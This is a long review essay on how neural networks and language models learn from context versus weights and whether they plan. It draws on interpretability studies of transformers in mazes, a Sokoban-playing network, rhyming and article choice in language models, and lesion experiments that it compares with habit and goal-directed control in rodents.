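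The result does not establish that the network plans. If both states are equally likely to be the better one at first, a win in one of them raises the probability that it is the better one to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The transition probabilities stayed the same for a million training trials, so the weights could store a fixed rule for acting on that inference, like the more sophisticated shortcut that Akam and colleagues warned about. The researchers' analysis of several earlier trials helps to rule out only the simpler shortcut. Their planning algorithm also tracked which state was better, so the network could match it closely either by planning or by following the fixed rule.

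Reversing the task's transitions while the network's weights stay frozen would be a more demanding test. A network that had stored the transition rule, which was fixed in training, would keep choosing the option that used to lead to the better state. It would still adapt to changes in reward, which varied in training.

### The proposed match to dopamine and prefrontal cortex

The DeepMind team proposed that the brain learns in a similar way, with the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it forming the recurrent network. In their account, dopamine carries the prediction error that slowly adjusts the connections, while the fast learning happens in the network's activity.

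In a common version of the two-system account, dopamine trains model-free responses, while the prefrontal cortex handles model-based control separately. The team suggests instead that dopamine helps train the prefrontal cortex to carry out model-based control. This could explain why Daw and colleagues found traces of model-based values in the ventral striatum's prediction-error signal. If the recurrent network supplies the reward estimate, the prediction error will reflect whatever that network has learned about the task.

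Google DeepMind also argues that dopamine both adjusts connections and carries information that the network can use immediately. In one simulation, the network received its prediction error as an input in place of the reward. When the researchers altered this input, the network's choices changed much as rats' choices do when experimenters block or trigger dopamine activity. Researchers usually explain the rat result by saying that dopamine changed the strength of connections, but the simulation produced a similar shift while the network's weights were frozen.

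Their theory predicts that disrupting brief dopamine signals during initial training should interfere with the development of model-based control. The simulations can't show that the brain develops model-based control this way. They also provide little evidence about the division between the dorsomedial striatum (DMS) and dorsolateral striatum (DLS), because most of them model the whole prefrontal cortex as a single network without specialised regions. The researchers leave open how to interpret evidence that the brain has both model-based and model-free systems.

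### Blocked and interleaved practice in one network

The DeepMind networks had frozen weights, which showed what activity could do by itself. In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) let both activity and weights adapt to the same task. They wanted to explain why the best order of practice depends on the categories being learned. When a simple rule separates two categories, people learn better from blocked practice, with all the examples of one category before any of the other. When no simple rule separates them, people learn better from interleaved practice, which mixes the two. Many psychologists explain this with two systems, one that looks for rules and another that learns gradually by trial and error.

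The researchers used items with two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line. Each feature had eight possible values, which gave 64 items. In the rule-like task, one feature determined the category, so that short lines might belong to A and long ones to B. In the rotated task, they rotated the boundary between the categories by 45 degrees, so that the category depended on both features. They trained the network on 16 items from each category, either blocked or interleaved, then tested it on the other 32. They ran every combination of task and practice order, in a two-by-two design.

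A transformer with random starting weights did better with interleaved practice on both tasks. During blocked practice, the weight changes for category B overwrote what it had learned about A. The researchers therefore trained other transformers on 12,000 different category tasks, so that they learned to infer a new category from examples in their input. With frozen weights, these networks could solve new rule-like tasks, and did better when the examples were blocked. They did much worse on rotated tasks.

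Russin and colleagues then let the prepared networks change their weights while learning a new task. On the rule-like task with blocked practice, in-context learning gave nearly perfect answers from the start, and the weights changed little. On the rotated task, in-context learning failed and the weights changed much more. Interleaved practice worked better there because blocked practice again caused forgetting. The networks thus reproduced both human effects.

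In-context learning suppresses weight change because a network that already answers correctly using the examples in its input has little error to learn from. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, training with the usual measure of error pushes the score for that answer up in proportion to 1 − p. This push is 50 times as large when the examples leave p at 0.5 as when they raise it to 0.99. The exact weight change also depends on the training method.

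Russin and colleagues found a trade-off between flexibility and retention. They randomly blocked the network's attention to some of the examples in its input, to imitate a heavy load on working memory. The network then generalised less well and made more errors while learning, but its weights changed more, and it remembered the answers better when all the examples were later removed from the input. People who learn simple responses under a heavier working-memory load also learn more slowly and remember more afterwards.

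The second set of experiments tested whether the network could combine rules. The researchers showed it coloured animals at positions on a five-by-five grid, where the colour gave one coordinate and the animal gave the other. After nine examples, it had to place the other 16 combinations. In the original human study, 47 of 58 people managed this after blocked practice and 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. Transformers that could learn only through their weights eventually memorised the nine examples but failed on the rest. The prepared networks placed new combinations almost perfectly after blocked examples. When the researchers rotated the grid, in-context learning failed and interleaved practice again worked better.

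The researchers partly built the blocked advantage into their networks by making every preparation task rule-like and blocked. They confirmed that whether the advantage appears depends on these training data. The experiments therefore show that one network can produce both effects, but not that it would after any kind of training. Stronger evidence comes from two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which also did better with blocked examples on the grid task, though nobody had prepared them for it.

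Russin and colleagues argue that in-context and in-weight learning need not be separate systems, even though they behave much like the two systems in psychologists' theories. Their networks give this some support because they were built without separate modules. However, training could still have produced parts with different jobs, and behaviour alone can't show whether it did. None of the tasks changed the value of an outcome either, so when a network can't find a rule and falls back on gradual learning, that doesn't show it has formed a habit in the sense of the devaluation test.

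### How in-context learning appears and fades

In 2023, Aaditya Singh and other researchers found that transformers could acquire in-context learning and then lose it while they continued to train on the same task. In-context learning might have been expected to last if success in context suppresses weight change. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced this acquisition and loss in a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*.

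Each training example contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image for the network to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two. As in the vocabulary lesson with *chat*, two methods gave the right answer. The network could copy the label from the context, or it could store each character's label in its weights, since all 12,800 characters kept the same labels throughout training.

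The researchers swapped the two labels in the context to test whether the network was following the context or recalling the labels it had learned in training. Early on, it mainly followed the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training examples, both strategies were present, and the balance gradually shifted toward recall. By the end, the network gave the learned label almost every time.

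The trained network still used the context, however. When the correct label appeared there without a matching image, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was absent, it did barely better than chance. It had learned which label belonged to each character, but could use what it had learned only when the label was in the context to copy. The "in-weight" and "in-context" strategies were therefore not fully separate, and they even shared some internal components.

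In-context learning doesn't always fade. In the main experiments, the context usually contained a different drawing of the character the network had to label. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing instead, in-context learning persisted.

### Why common items might become rigid first

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the appearance and fading of in-context learning with a simple model that chooses between two predictors:

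f = αg + (1 − α)h

The in-weight predictor g ignores the context and stores an answer for each item. The in-context predictor h uses the labels in the context. The gate α can vary by input. In the simplest version, α is 1 when g's expected error is no larger than h's, and 0 otherwise.

Early in training, g has seen too few examples of most items to be reliable. It improves as those examples accumulate, while h remains limited by misleading labels in the context. Suppose there are ten possible labels and an item always has the same one. After N examples, the estimator that Chan and colleagues use for g gives the correct label a probability of

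(N + 0.5) / (N + 5)

If the context contains eight labelled examples, four of them with the correct label, h can give the correct label a probability of at most about 0.873 under the settings the researchers use to illustrate their theory.

| Examples of this item in training | In-weight probability of the correct label | Best in-context probability | Predictor the gate selects |
|---|---|---|---|
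| 1 | 0.250 | 0.873 | In-context |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.873 | In-context |
| 31 | 0.875 | 0.873 | In-weight |
| 100 | 0.957 | 0.873 | In-weight |

The gate switches from context to memory at an item's 31st example. An item that appears once in every ten training examples reaches that point after about 310 of them, while one that appears once in 100,000 needs about 3.1 million. Between those two points, a single model would answer from memory for the common item and from context for the rare one, which would look like rigid behaviour in familiar situations and flexible behaviour in unfamiliar ones. This pattern also fits earlier findings that in-context learning emerges when the training data include many rare classes, and that both kinds of learning develop when a few classes are common and most are rare.

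Chan and colleagues trained transformers on similar data, and the networks' behaviour broadly matched the model's predictions. Fine-tuning the language model Gemini Nano to memorise certain facts also reduced its in-context learning. But the researchers built the two predictors and the gate into their model, much as Moskovitz and colleagues built in two networks, so the agreement doesn't show that a transformer contains a gate. The theory works best when memory eventually becomes more accurate than the context, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain the 2023 result, where the two methods could in principle do equally well.

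Other researchers explain fading by speed or complexity. According to *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Nguyen and Reddy propose that networks acquire in-context learning faster, but a penalty on the weights involved can later cause it to fade. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a network first uses a simpler general solution and later switches to a more complex memorising one that reduces its error. The paper's evidence includes a single-layer transformer in which induction heads never form, so the loss of an induction head can't explain every case of fading.

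### A switch in behaviour with no second mechanism

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that fading doesn't require two competing circuits. They studied a task in which the input contains several pairs of numbers generated by a hidden rule, and the learner must predict the next number. For example, training might include only two rules, y = x and y = 3x, while the test uses y = 2.4x. A learner that has found a general method will infer the slope from the examples and predict 4.8 when x is 2. A learner that has memorised the training rules also uses the examples, but only to choose between the rules it has seen. It will pick y = 3x, which fits better, and predict about 6.

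Turnbull and Simon used kernel machines, which compare a new input with their training examples using a fixed measure of similarity. Unlike a deep network, a kernel machine doesn't learn new internal features, so it can't build competing circuits. As the number of training examples grew, the kernel machine first learned the average of the training rules, then came close to the general method, and finally moved towards memorising. Its errors on new rules therefore fell and then rose, while its errors on the training rules kept falling.

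The general method was roughly a simplified version of the memorising one. The learner became less flexible by adding finer detail to the same solution, rather than by switching from one solution to another. Much of the later rise in error is a theoretical prediction for very large amounts of data, but the theory's predictions closely matched the experiments in the range the researchers could test.

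They also trained transformers, which do learn new features. Spreading the training rules more evenly, as in a bell curve, substantially delayed memorisation without changing the number of rules. This suggests that the theory applies at least partly to transformers, though it doesn't show that flexible behaviour fades for this reason in every transformer. Singh and colleagues could distinguish two strategies inside the small transformer they studied, but a change from flexible to rigid behaviour is not by itself evidence that a second mechanism has taken over.

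### Is fading a form of overtraining?

As with overtrained rats, the learner at first responds to new information, but after much more practice it gives its old response. Some circumstances can prevent this change, as they did for Colwill and Rescorla's rats, which were trained with several responses and foods.

The swapped-label test, however, has the same limit as Hardwick's experiment with people, because it changes which answer is correct but not the value of a correct answer. Fading could make a network insensitive to a new pairing without affecting how it responds when an outcome's value changes.

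The trained networks also show that in-weight learning is not the same as habit. The network with z = 4v − 2 stores its whole procedure in its weights, yet it responds to devaluation immediately. The frozen weights of the DeepMind networks even hold a procedure for learning from new rewards. In-context learning always depends on weights, because they determine what the network does with its context.

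Behaviour that a network learns from its context can also be rigid. A recurrent network with frozen weights could learn to repeat whichever action it had taken most often in the current episode, regardless of the reward it earned. This would implement the value-free habit rule from the formal models entirely in the network's activity. Both rigid and flexible behaviour can therefore be learned either in the weights or from context.

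| Source of the response | Depends on the outcome's current value | Ignores the outcome's current value |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed during training | Press only when v = 1 | Press whenever the lever is in view |
| Acquired from the context | Combine a new lever–food pairing with the food's new value | Repeat the most frequent recent action |

The silencing experiments showed that overtrained rodents keep their knowledge of outcomes, but a network whose in-context learning has faded may have lost the procedure itself, because later training changed the weights that carried it out. We can't tell from the network's failure to use the context whether the procedure is still there.

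Schulz and Scheuber have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would test overtraining more directly. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, devalue an outcome, and test both without feedback. They would also check whether each copy still encoded which response earned which outcome. If only the long-trained copy kept responding for the devalued outcome, and it still encoded these relationships, the result would favour a strong habit over weak goal-directed control. If both copies encoded them poorly and were similarly insensitive to devaluation, the result would favour weak goal-directed control.

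Even the expected result would be ambiguous in a language model, because the model was trained on descriptions of habits and could reproduce the pattern they describe. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore describe the experiment's training history to a copy that hadn't undergone it. If that copy behaved like the trained one, the experiment couldn't separate the effects of practice from those of a description of it. Starting a new conversation would also help show whether a response came from the weights or depended on the earlier context, because only a response from the weights would remain.

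## Looking inside trained networks

A network that adapts to new rewards may be planning or following a rule stored during training, and researchers often can't tell which from its choices alone. In an artificial network, they can record and change every number that the units pass along, which nobody can do in a rat's brain. But as with brain recordings, the information they find may have no effect on what the network does.

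### Methods for examining a network

The simplest method is linear decoding. Researchers record a network's activity on many inputs, then train a linear probe to predict something they already know about each input, such as the distance to a goal. The probe multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results, so it can do little computation of its own. If it predicts well on new inputs, the network's activity contains the information in a simple form.

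Attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to one output. One method, integrated gradients, changes the input in small steps from a neutral version to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part along the way.

Other methods interfere with the network. In a transformer, researchers can mask attention, which blocks information from passing from one input item to another, and see whether the answer gets worse. They can also patch activity, copying it from a run on one input into a run on a different input. If the answer changes to fit the first input, later stages must be using the copied activity. In circuit tracing, researchers disturb each connection between components in turn, keep the connections that affect the output, and try to work out what the remaining circuit computes.

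### A transformer that learns new mazes

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) used most of these methods on small three-layer transformers. Each input to the network was a list of memories followed by a query. A memory recorded one step of another agent's exploration: a position, the action taken there, the next position, and whether there was a reward. The query gave the position where the network had to act. During training, a program supplied the best action for each query and adjusted the weights to make that action more likely. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the network had to learn about a new maze from the memories alone.

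One set of networks navigated gridworlds, which were open five-by-five grids with a reward on one square. A list of ten numbers represented each square, and every gridworld used new lists, so the network could not recognise a square from an earlier grid. Another set navigated tree mazes, modelled on a maze that mice learn quickly. The path forked repeatedly over seven levels, giving 127 positions, and the reward was at one of the dead ends. The network could go back towards the entrance, take the left or right branch, or stay where it was.

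In new gridworlds, the transformer did almost as well as possible once its memories included a single reward, even from squares at least six steps away. Fang and Rajan trained two standard model-free learners on the same memories until their stored values settled, and both collected less reward than the transformer. This was expected, because the transformer had already trained on many similar grids and the other learners had no earlier training.

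The network also found shortcuts. In two test layouts, its memories contained only a roundabout route to the reward, but it took the shortest route in over 60% of runs, compared with 2% for a policy that moved at random. Its path often went through squares that were missing from its memories. If a rat did this, many psychologists would conclude that it was using a map to plan.

### Testing for stored values and path planning

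A model-free learner should store a value for its current position, and this value should fall as the distance to the reward grows. The researchers defined the value as γ^d, where d is the number of moves to the reward and γ is the discount factor. They tried to decode it from the network's activity at the query.

In gridworlds, Fang and Rajan could decode the value γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the reward, but their decoding was even more accurate when d was the straight-line distance. Suppose γ is 0.8. A square three columns and three rows from the reward is six moves away, so its true value is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. A square four columns away in the same row has a true value of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The straight-line distances are about 4.2 and 4, which give nearly equal values of 0.39 and 0.41. The network can't move diagonally, so straight-line values would be a poor guide to how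 soon it could get the reward. They concluded that the probe was picking up a spatial map and could roughly reconstruct the value from it, even though the network had not calculated that value.

In tree mazes, the probe decoded values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. A network starting at one dead end may need 12 moves to reach another, so these values could not have guided it for most of the way.

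To plan a route step by step, the network would have to use memories of the positions between its current position and the reward. Attribution showed that memories from near the two ends of the route strongly influenced the choice, while memories from the middle had little or no influence. The researchers then masked the query's attention to all memories of a given position, one layer at a time. Masking positions in the middle of the route did not make the network's choices worse.

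These tests don't rule out every kind of stored value or planning. A linear probe can miss a value that the network encodes nonlinearly. The planning tests cover only the computation at the query. Each memory in a transformer can draw on earlier memories before the query arrives, so the network could link the steps of a route in advance and not need to retrace them at the query. Something close to this seems to happen in the tree mazes.

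### A direction on a map, and tags on memories

Fang and Rajan propose that in gridworlds the network first assembles a map. Each memory connects two neighbouring squares, and the network joins these memories until its activity reflects the layout of the whole grid. It then works out the direction from the query's position to the reward's and chooses the move closest to that direction. If the reward is three columns to the right and two rows up, for example, the direction is about 34 degrees above horizontal, which is closer to "right" than to "up".

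Several results support this account. When the network had only one memory, its activity for the 25 squares had no visible spatial order, but after 250 steps of exploration the activity resembled the grid. Squares in the same place on different grids also came to produce similar activity, although the numbers representing them were unrelated. By the second layer, a probe could decode the direction of the reward and the query's position to within one square. Masking memories near the query or the reward impaired the network's choices when done in the second layer but not in the first or third, which suggests that the second layer computes the direction.

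This procedure explains the shortcuts without assuming that the network simulates a route. It would presumably fail if a wall stood between the network and the reward, but the grids had no inner walls, so training didn't require anything more elaborate.

The network used a different procedure in tree mazes, where the best move is nearly always to go back towards the entrance. Only six of the 127 positions, those on the path from the entrance to the reward, require a left or right turn. The proposed algorithm has three stages:

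1. While processing its memories, the network links steps backwards from the reward to the entrance and tags the memories that lie on this path.
2. When the query arrives, the network checks whether any memory of the current position has a tag. If none does, it goes back towards the entrance.
3. If it finds a tag, it reads the correct turn from the tagged memory.

The researchers could decode the tag from the memories. When they made the last layer's query attend only to memories of the current position, the network's choice did not change. The network still chose correctly when they allowed only tagged memories, whether the remembered step went towards the reward or away from it, but its choices got worse when they allowed only untagged ones. A memory of moving away from the reward can be useful because the network also works out the opposite of the remembered action.

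Linking steps backwards from a reward is a large part of planning. This network does it before it knows where it will have to act, and stores the result alongside the original memories. Fang and Rajan place the strategy outside the usual division between model-free and model-based learning. It could also count as planning in advance, if planning is defined broadly.

In this maze, one procedure produces both rigid and flexible behaviour. At most positions the network goes back towards the entrance regardless of where the reward is, which would look like a habit. At the other six positions, its choice depends on where the reward is. The proposed algorithm has only a default and a check for exceptions, with no habit system that competes with a planner.

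The researchers did not devalue the reward, but when they erased all reward information from the memories, the network defaulted to going towards the entrance. If they had instead added a memory showing that the rewarded position was now empty, the network might well have ignored it, because rewards never moved within a maze during training.

### How much this overturns earlier readings

Fang and Rajan contrast their results with earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2016) and Ritter and colleagues (2018). Based on the behaviour of similar networks, both groups suggested that networks trained to learn within an episode carry out a form of model-based planning. The DeepMind network that showed the model-based pattern on the two-step task belongs to the same line of research.

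The new results weaken the inference from behaviour to planning, because a network that learned quickly and took shortcuts needed neither a stored value nor a step-by-step search to choose. They do not show that the earlier networks failed to plan. Those were recurrent networks that learned from reward on other tasks, and Fang and Rajan accept that training may produce more typical planners in other settings.

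The training method may also determine which algorithm a network learns. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained simplified transformers to imitate a teacher that was learning from reward. With their weights fixed, the trained networks carried out standard model-free methods in their activity and performed well in new environments. Fang and Rajan's networks were trained on the best action rather than the steps of a learner, so they could learn any procedure that produced that action.

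Fang and Rajan trained five networks for each setting of the task and analysed only the one that performed best, so another network might have used a different method. But they repeated the attribution test in tree mazes with a six-layer network, and again found that the network relied on memories near its position and near the reward.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence that a network trained without a model can plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward alone, on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The network performed three rounds of internal computation before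 each move.

One definition of planning has three conditions. The network must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate these plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must affect what it does.

To look for plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe read only the network's activity at the location for that square, and it did far better than a probe that read the same square of the board. The predictions for all 64 squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

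Most of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from changes in these routes. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some puzzles it began with an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded routes became better predictions of its later actions. Extra time began to help the network solve more puzzles at about the same point in training as its decoded plans became accurate.

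The researchers then altered the network's plans in puzzles they had built with a short route and a long route. The network normally took the short one. A probe has a set of weights for each answer, and adding those weights to the activity at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the network then solved by the long route. For comparison, they made the same changes with weights from untrained probes.

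| Layer altered | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with untrained probes varied widely from probe to probe, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. The network therefore uses the information it contains about its future moves, and changing a few squares of the plan can redirect the rest of the game.

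It is less certain that the network evaluates plans as a planner would. A process that repeatedly repairs broken routes could produce the same changes without assigning a value to each route. The network's design also made planning easier, because it had a separate location for each square of the board and several rounds to spread information between those locations. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network of another design, but say it is still unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

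The Sokoban network and the maze transformers had to solve different problems. Moving towards the goal works on an open grid but fails among walls and boxes, where the order of moves matters. A three-layer transformer also has only three stages in which to reach a decision. These differences may explain why training produced something closer to search in Sokoban, but no one has compared the two designs on the same puzzle.

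No one devalued an outcome in Sokoban either. As with the frozen lever-pressing network, a change in value that never reached the input would not alter the network's behaviour, even if the network planned every push.

### Two mechanisms for predicting the same sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) asked whether memorising and in-context learning use different mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, which is defined by a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The researchers made a fixed set of tables before training and varied the number of tables between experiments.

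A network can predict well in two ways. It can count what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works even for a new table. Or it can store all the training tables in its weights, use the sequence to recognise which table is in use, and look up the probabilities. The second method needs a shorter sequence but fails on new tables.

Gibson and colleagues traced a different circuit for each method. Both circuits begin with an attention layer that connects each symbol to the one before it. The counting circuit is an induction head, whose second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves what followed them. In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer instead averages information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence. The result, called a task vector, identifies the table. A later block of units combines the task vector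 with the current symbol to produce the prediction.

The researchers tested this by patching. They took the task vector from a sequence made with one table and inserted it into the network while it processed a sequence made with another. The network then predicted the next symbol according to the first table.

The two methods are therefore different algorithms, unlike the stages that Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines went through. But their circuits share the first attention layer, and the second attention layer does the matching in one and the averaging in the other, so the circuits are not separate parts of the network. Removing either layer would probably damage whichever method the network was using.

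Which circuit a network ends up with depends on how many tables it has to learn. With fewer than about 94, it memorised them and never built an induction head. With more, it built an induction head first, then gradually switched to memorising if there were fewer than about 7,000 tables. Above that number, the researchers expect the network never to switch, because it can't store and retrieve so many tables. They extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how long the switch took with fewer tables.

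Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race between the two circuits. If the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of the circuits' predictions, training gives more weight to whichever circuit currently predicts better, and each circuit then learns in proportion to its weight. When one circuit has a weight of 0.9, the other gets only a tenth of the training signal it would get alone, so a circuit with a small early lead can win even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

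To test this, they trained 64 networks with 94 tables and different random starting weights. Almost every network either formed an induction head early or had not formed one by the end of training. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Indicating which table was in use sped up memorising and raised the threshold tenfold. Both increases would be expected if memorising and forming an induction head were in a race.

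### How a memorised association holds back in-context learning

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar competition mathematically in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. Their network is given a list of word pairs, then the first word of one pair, and must supply the second. Each common word has a usual partner, as "Alan" is often followed by "Turing" in computer science books, but some lists pair the word with a different one. Rare words have no usual partner, so the network has to find the answer in the list.

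The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, training can change the weights only in a small number of directions, each corresponding to a simple operation. A two-layer transformer has 28 such directions, and four of them account for most of the learning. Three of the four make up an induction head, one for each of its steps. The fourth maps each common word directly to the word it is usually paired with.

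The direct association needs only one change to the weights, so it forms first. After that, the network already gives the right answer for common words with their usual partners, and those examples no longer teach the induction head anything. Only a fraction of the original training signal remains:

f = r + (1 − r)v

Here r is the proportion of queries with a rare word, and v is the proportion of common words whose partner in the list isn't the usual one. If r is 0.10 and v is 0.05, then f is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the induction head receives about a seventh of the signal. If r is 0.5 and v is 0.2, it receives 60%. Repeating the relevant pair in the list strengthens the signal roughly in proportion to the number of repeats. This fits earlier findings that rare items, varied associations and repetition within a context all favour in-context learning.

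Russin and colleagues found that success in context reduces what a network learns in its weights, whereas Musat and colleagues describe the reverse effect.

The researchers could also separate the two methods in this network by changing its weights. When they kept only the three induction directions, the network could only learn in context, and when they kept only the direct association, it could only give memorised answers. The proof assumes a simplified transformer in which some weights stay fixed, but the weights of ordinary two-layer networks without feed-forward blocks moved towards the predicted directions during training.

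Although the task has no outcome to devalue, the direct association is the closest thing in any of these networks to a stimulus-response link, because it goes from a word to an answer without using any other information. Memorising isn't always this rigid. Gibson's memorising circuit uses the whole sequence to produce its answer, and its prediction can change as soon as the evidence favours another table.

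### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues applied some of these methods to a much larger network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, as it steered through grid mazes. In behavioural tests, the model chose good moves less often in larger mazes and those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was not simply favouring particular directions. But when a maze had two equally short routes and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

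An agent can make a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal or because its internal map is inaccurate. Arghal and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart by decoding a model's map of the maze and judging its moves by that map. On average, about 83% of the model's moves were the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, about 58% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map.

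This is a reasonable way to separate bad aims from bad information, but some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is correct. The map also came from a nonlinear probe that identified up to 76% of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39% on mazes of the same size. The nonlinear probe may have recovered a map that the linear one could not read, but it also had more capacity to construct one itself.

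The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. A probe of its activity predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% afterwards, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%. Before the reasoning, predictions of the next five moves were fully correct in only 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activity therefore contained some information about later moves, but much less than a detailed plan would provide.

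Attempts to change the model's behaviour mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues patched in activity from mazes where the player or the goal was in another place. This altered the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the description of the maze or immediately before the move. Patching single layers where the probes had found the map had no effect. In Sokoban, changing the decoded plan changed how the game was played, but nobody has yet shown that the decoded map or plan guides this language model's moves.

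### From small networks to large models

Experiments on small networks can show that a given design can implement an algorithm, and sometimes which algorithm training produces. Some of these findings carry over to larger networks. Researchers first identified induction heads in language models, and small transformers trained on artificial sequences form them too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also notes that circuits for combining several facts look alike in a model with two billion parameters and in the far larger Claude models.

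Hanna and Ameisen found that planning depended on model size in five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a later word, "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and it had activity patterns that represented "accountant" before it wrote the article. Silencing these patterns made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

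Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning because the intended word affects the words before it. The same models planned less in rhyming couplets. Altering activity at the end of the first line made the larger models finish the second line with a different rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the rest of the line was no better suited to the new ending. In an earlier study that Hanna and Ameisen describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word in advance and built a line that led up to it. They conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks and do not develop one general mechanism.

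Large models can perform the same task differently. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, rhyme couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers then patched in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the others, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. Patching failed in these models because they used the last word of the first line throughout.

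A finding about a three-layer transformer is therefore weak evidence of how a particular large model chooses its actions. Large models have many more layers to combine information, and they can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which Fang and Rajan's networks could not do. Large models are also trained differently. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that learning to predict text puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training program supplies the correct next word even after the model has chosen badly. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan, though they did not test this.

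## Lesions in artificial networks and the logic of double dissociation

Neuropsychologists often infer separate mental systems from a double dissociation, in which damage in one patient impairs task 1 but spares task 2, and damage in another does the reverse. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes one patient who could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one system for looking up known words and another for applying spelling rules, and that each patient had lost one of them.

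The usual interpretation of the rodent lesions relies on similar reasoning, with goal-directed control and habit in place of the two kinds of reading. Nobody has a blueprint of the brain to check this inference against, but researchers know how they built an artificial network. They can damage a network that has no separate systems and see whether opposite deficits still appear.

### Rules and exceptions in a small network

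Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to turn one string of eight binary digits into another. It had to copy the string, but flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. The network had one layer of 16 hidden units, twice as many as the task required, and nothing in its design separated the two kinds of string. The table gives the percentage of strings the network got wrong after different kinds of damage.

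| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights together | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Cutting one connection impaired performance almost exclusively on the exceptions, and cutting another impaired it only on the rule strings. Someone who saw these two results without knowing the network might well have proposed separate systems for rules and exceptions.

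The network's size caused this. Some units and connections influenced the output so strongly that losing one disrupted a whole set of strings, although none had a recognisable function. Learning wasn't necessary for the effect, since even in networks with completely random weights, differences between rule strings and exceptions that should have occurred 1% of the time occurred 8% of the time.

### Why the effect fades in larger networks

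In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater reported that these double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew. Removing units or connections, shrinking the weights and adding noise to them all harmed performance on exceptions more than on items that followed a rule. Bullinaria's explanation is that items that follow the same rule push the weights in the same direction during training, so their effects add up, while exceptions push against them. By the end of training, items that follow the rule usually bring the total input to an output unit further past the level needed for a correct answer than exceptions do.

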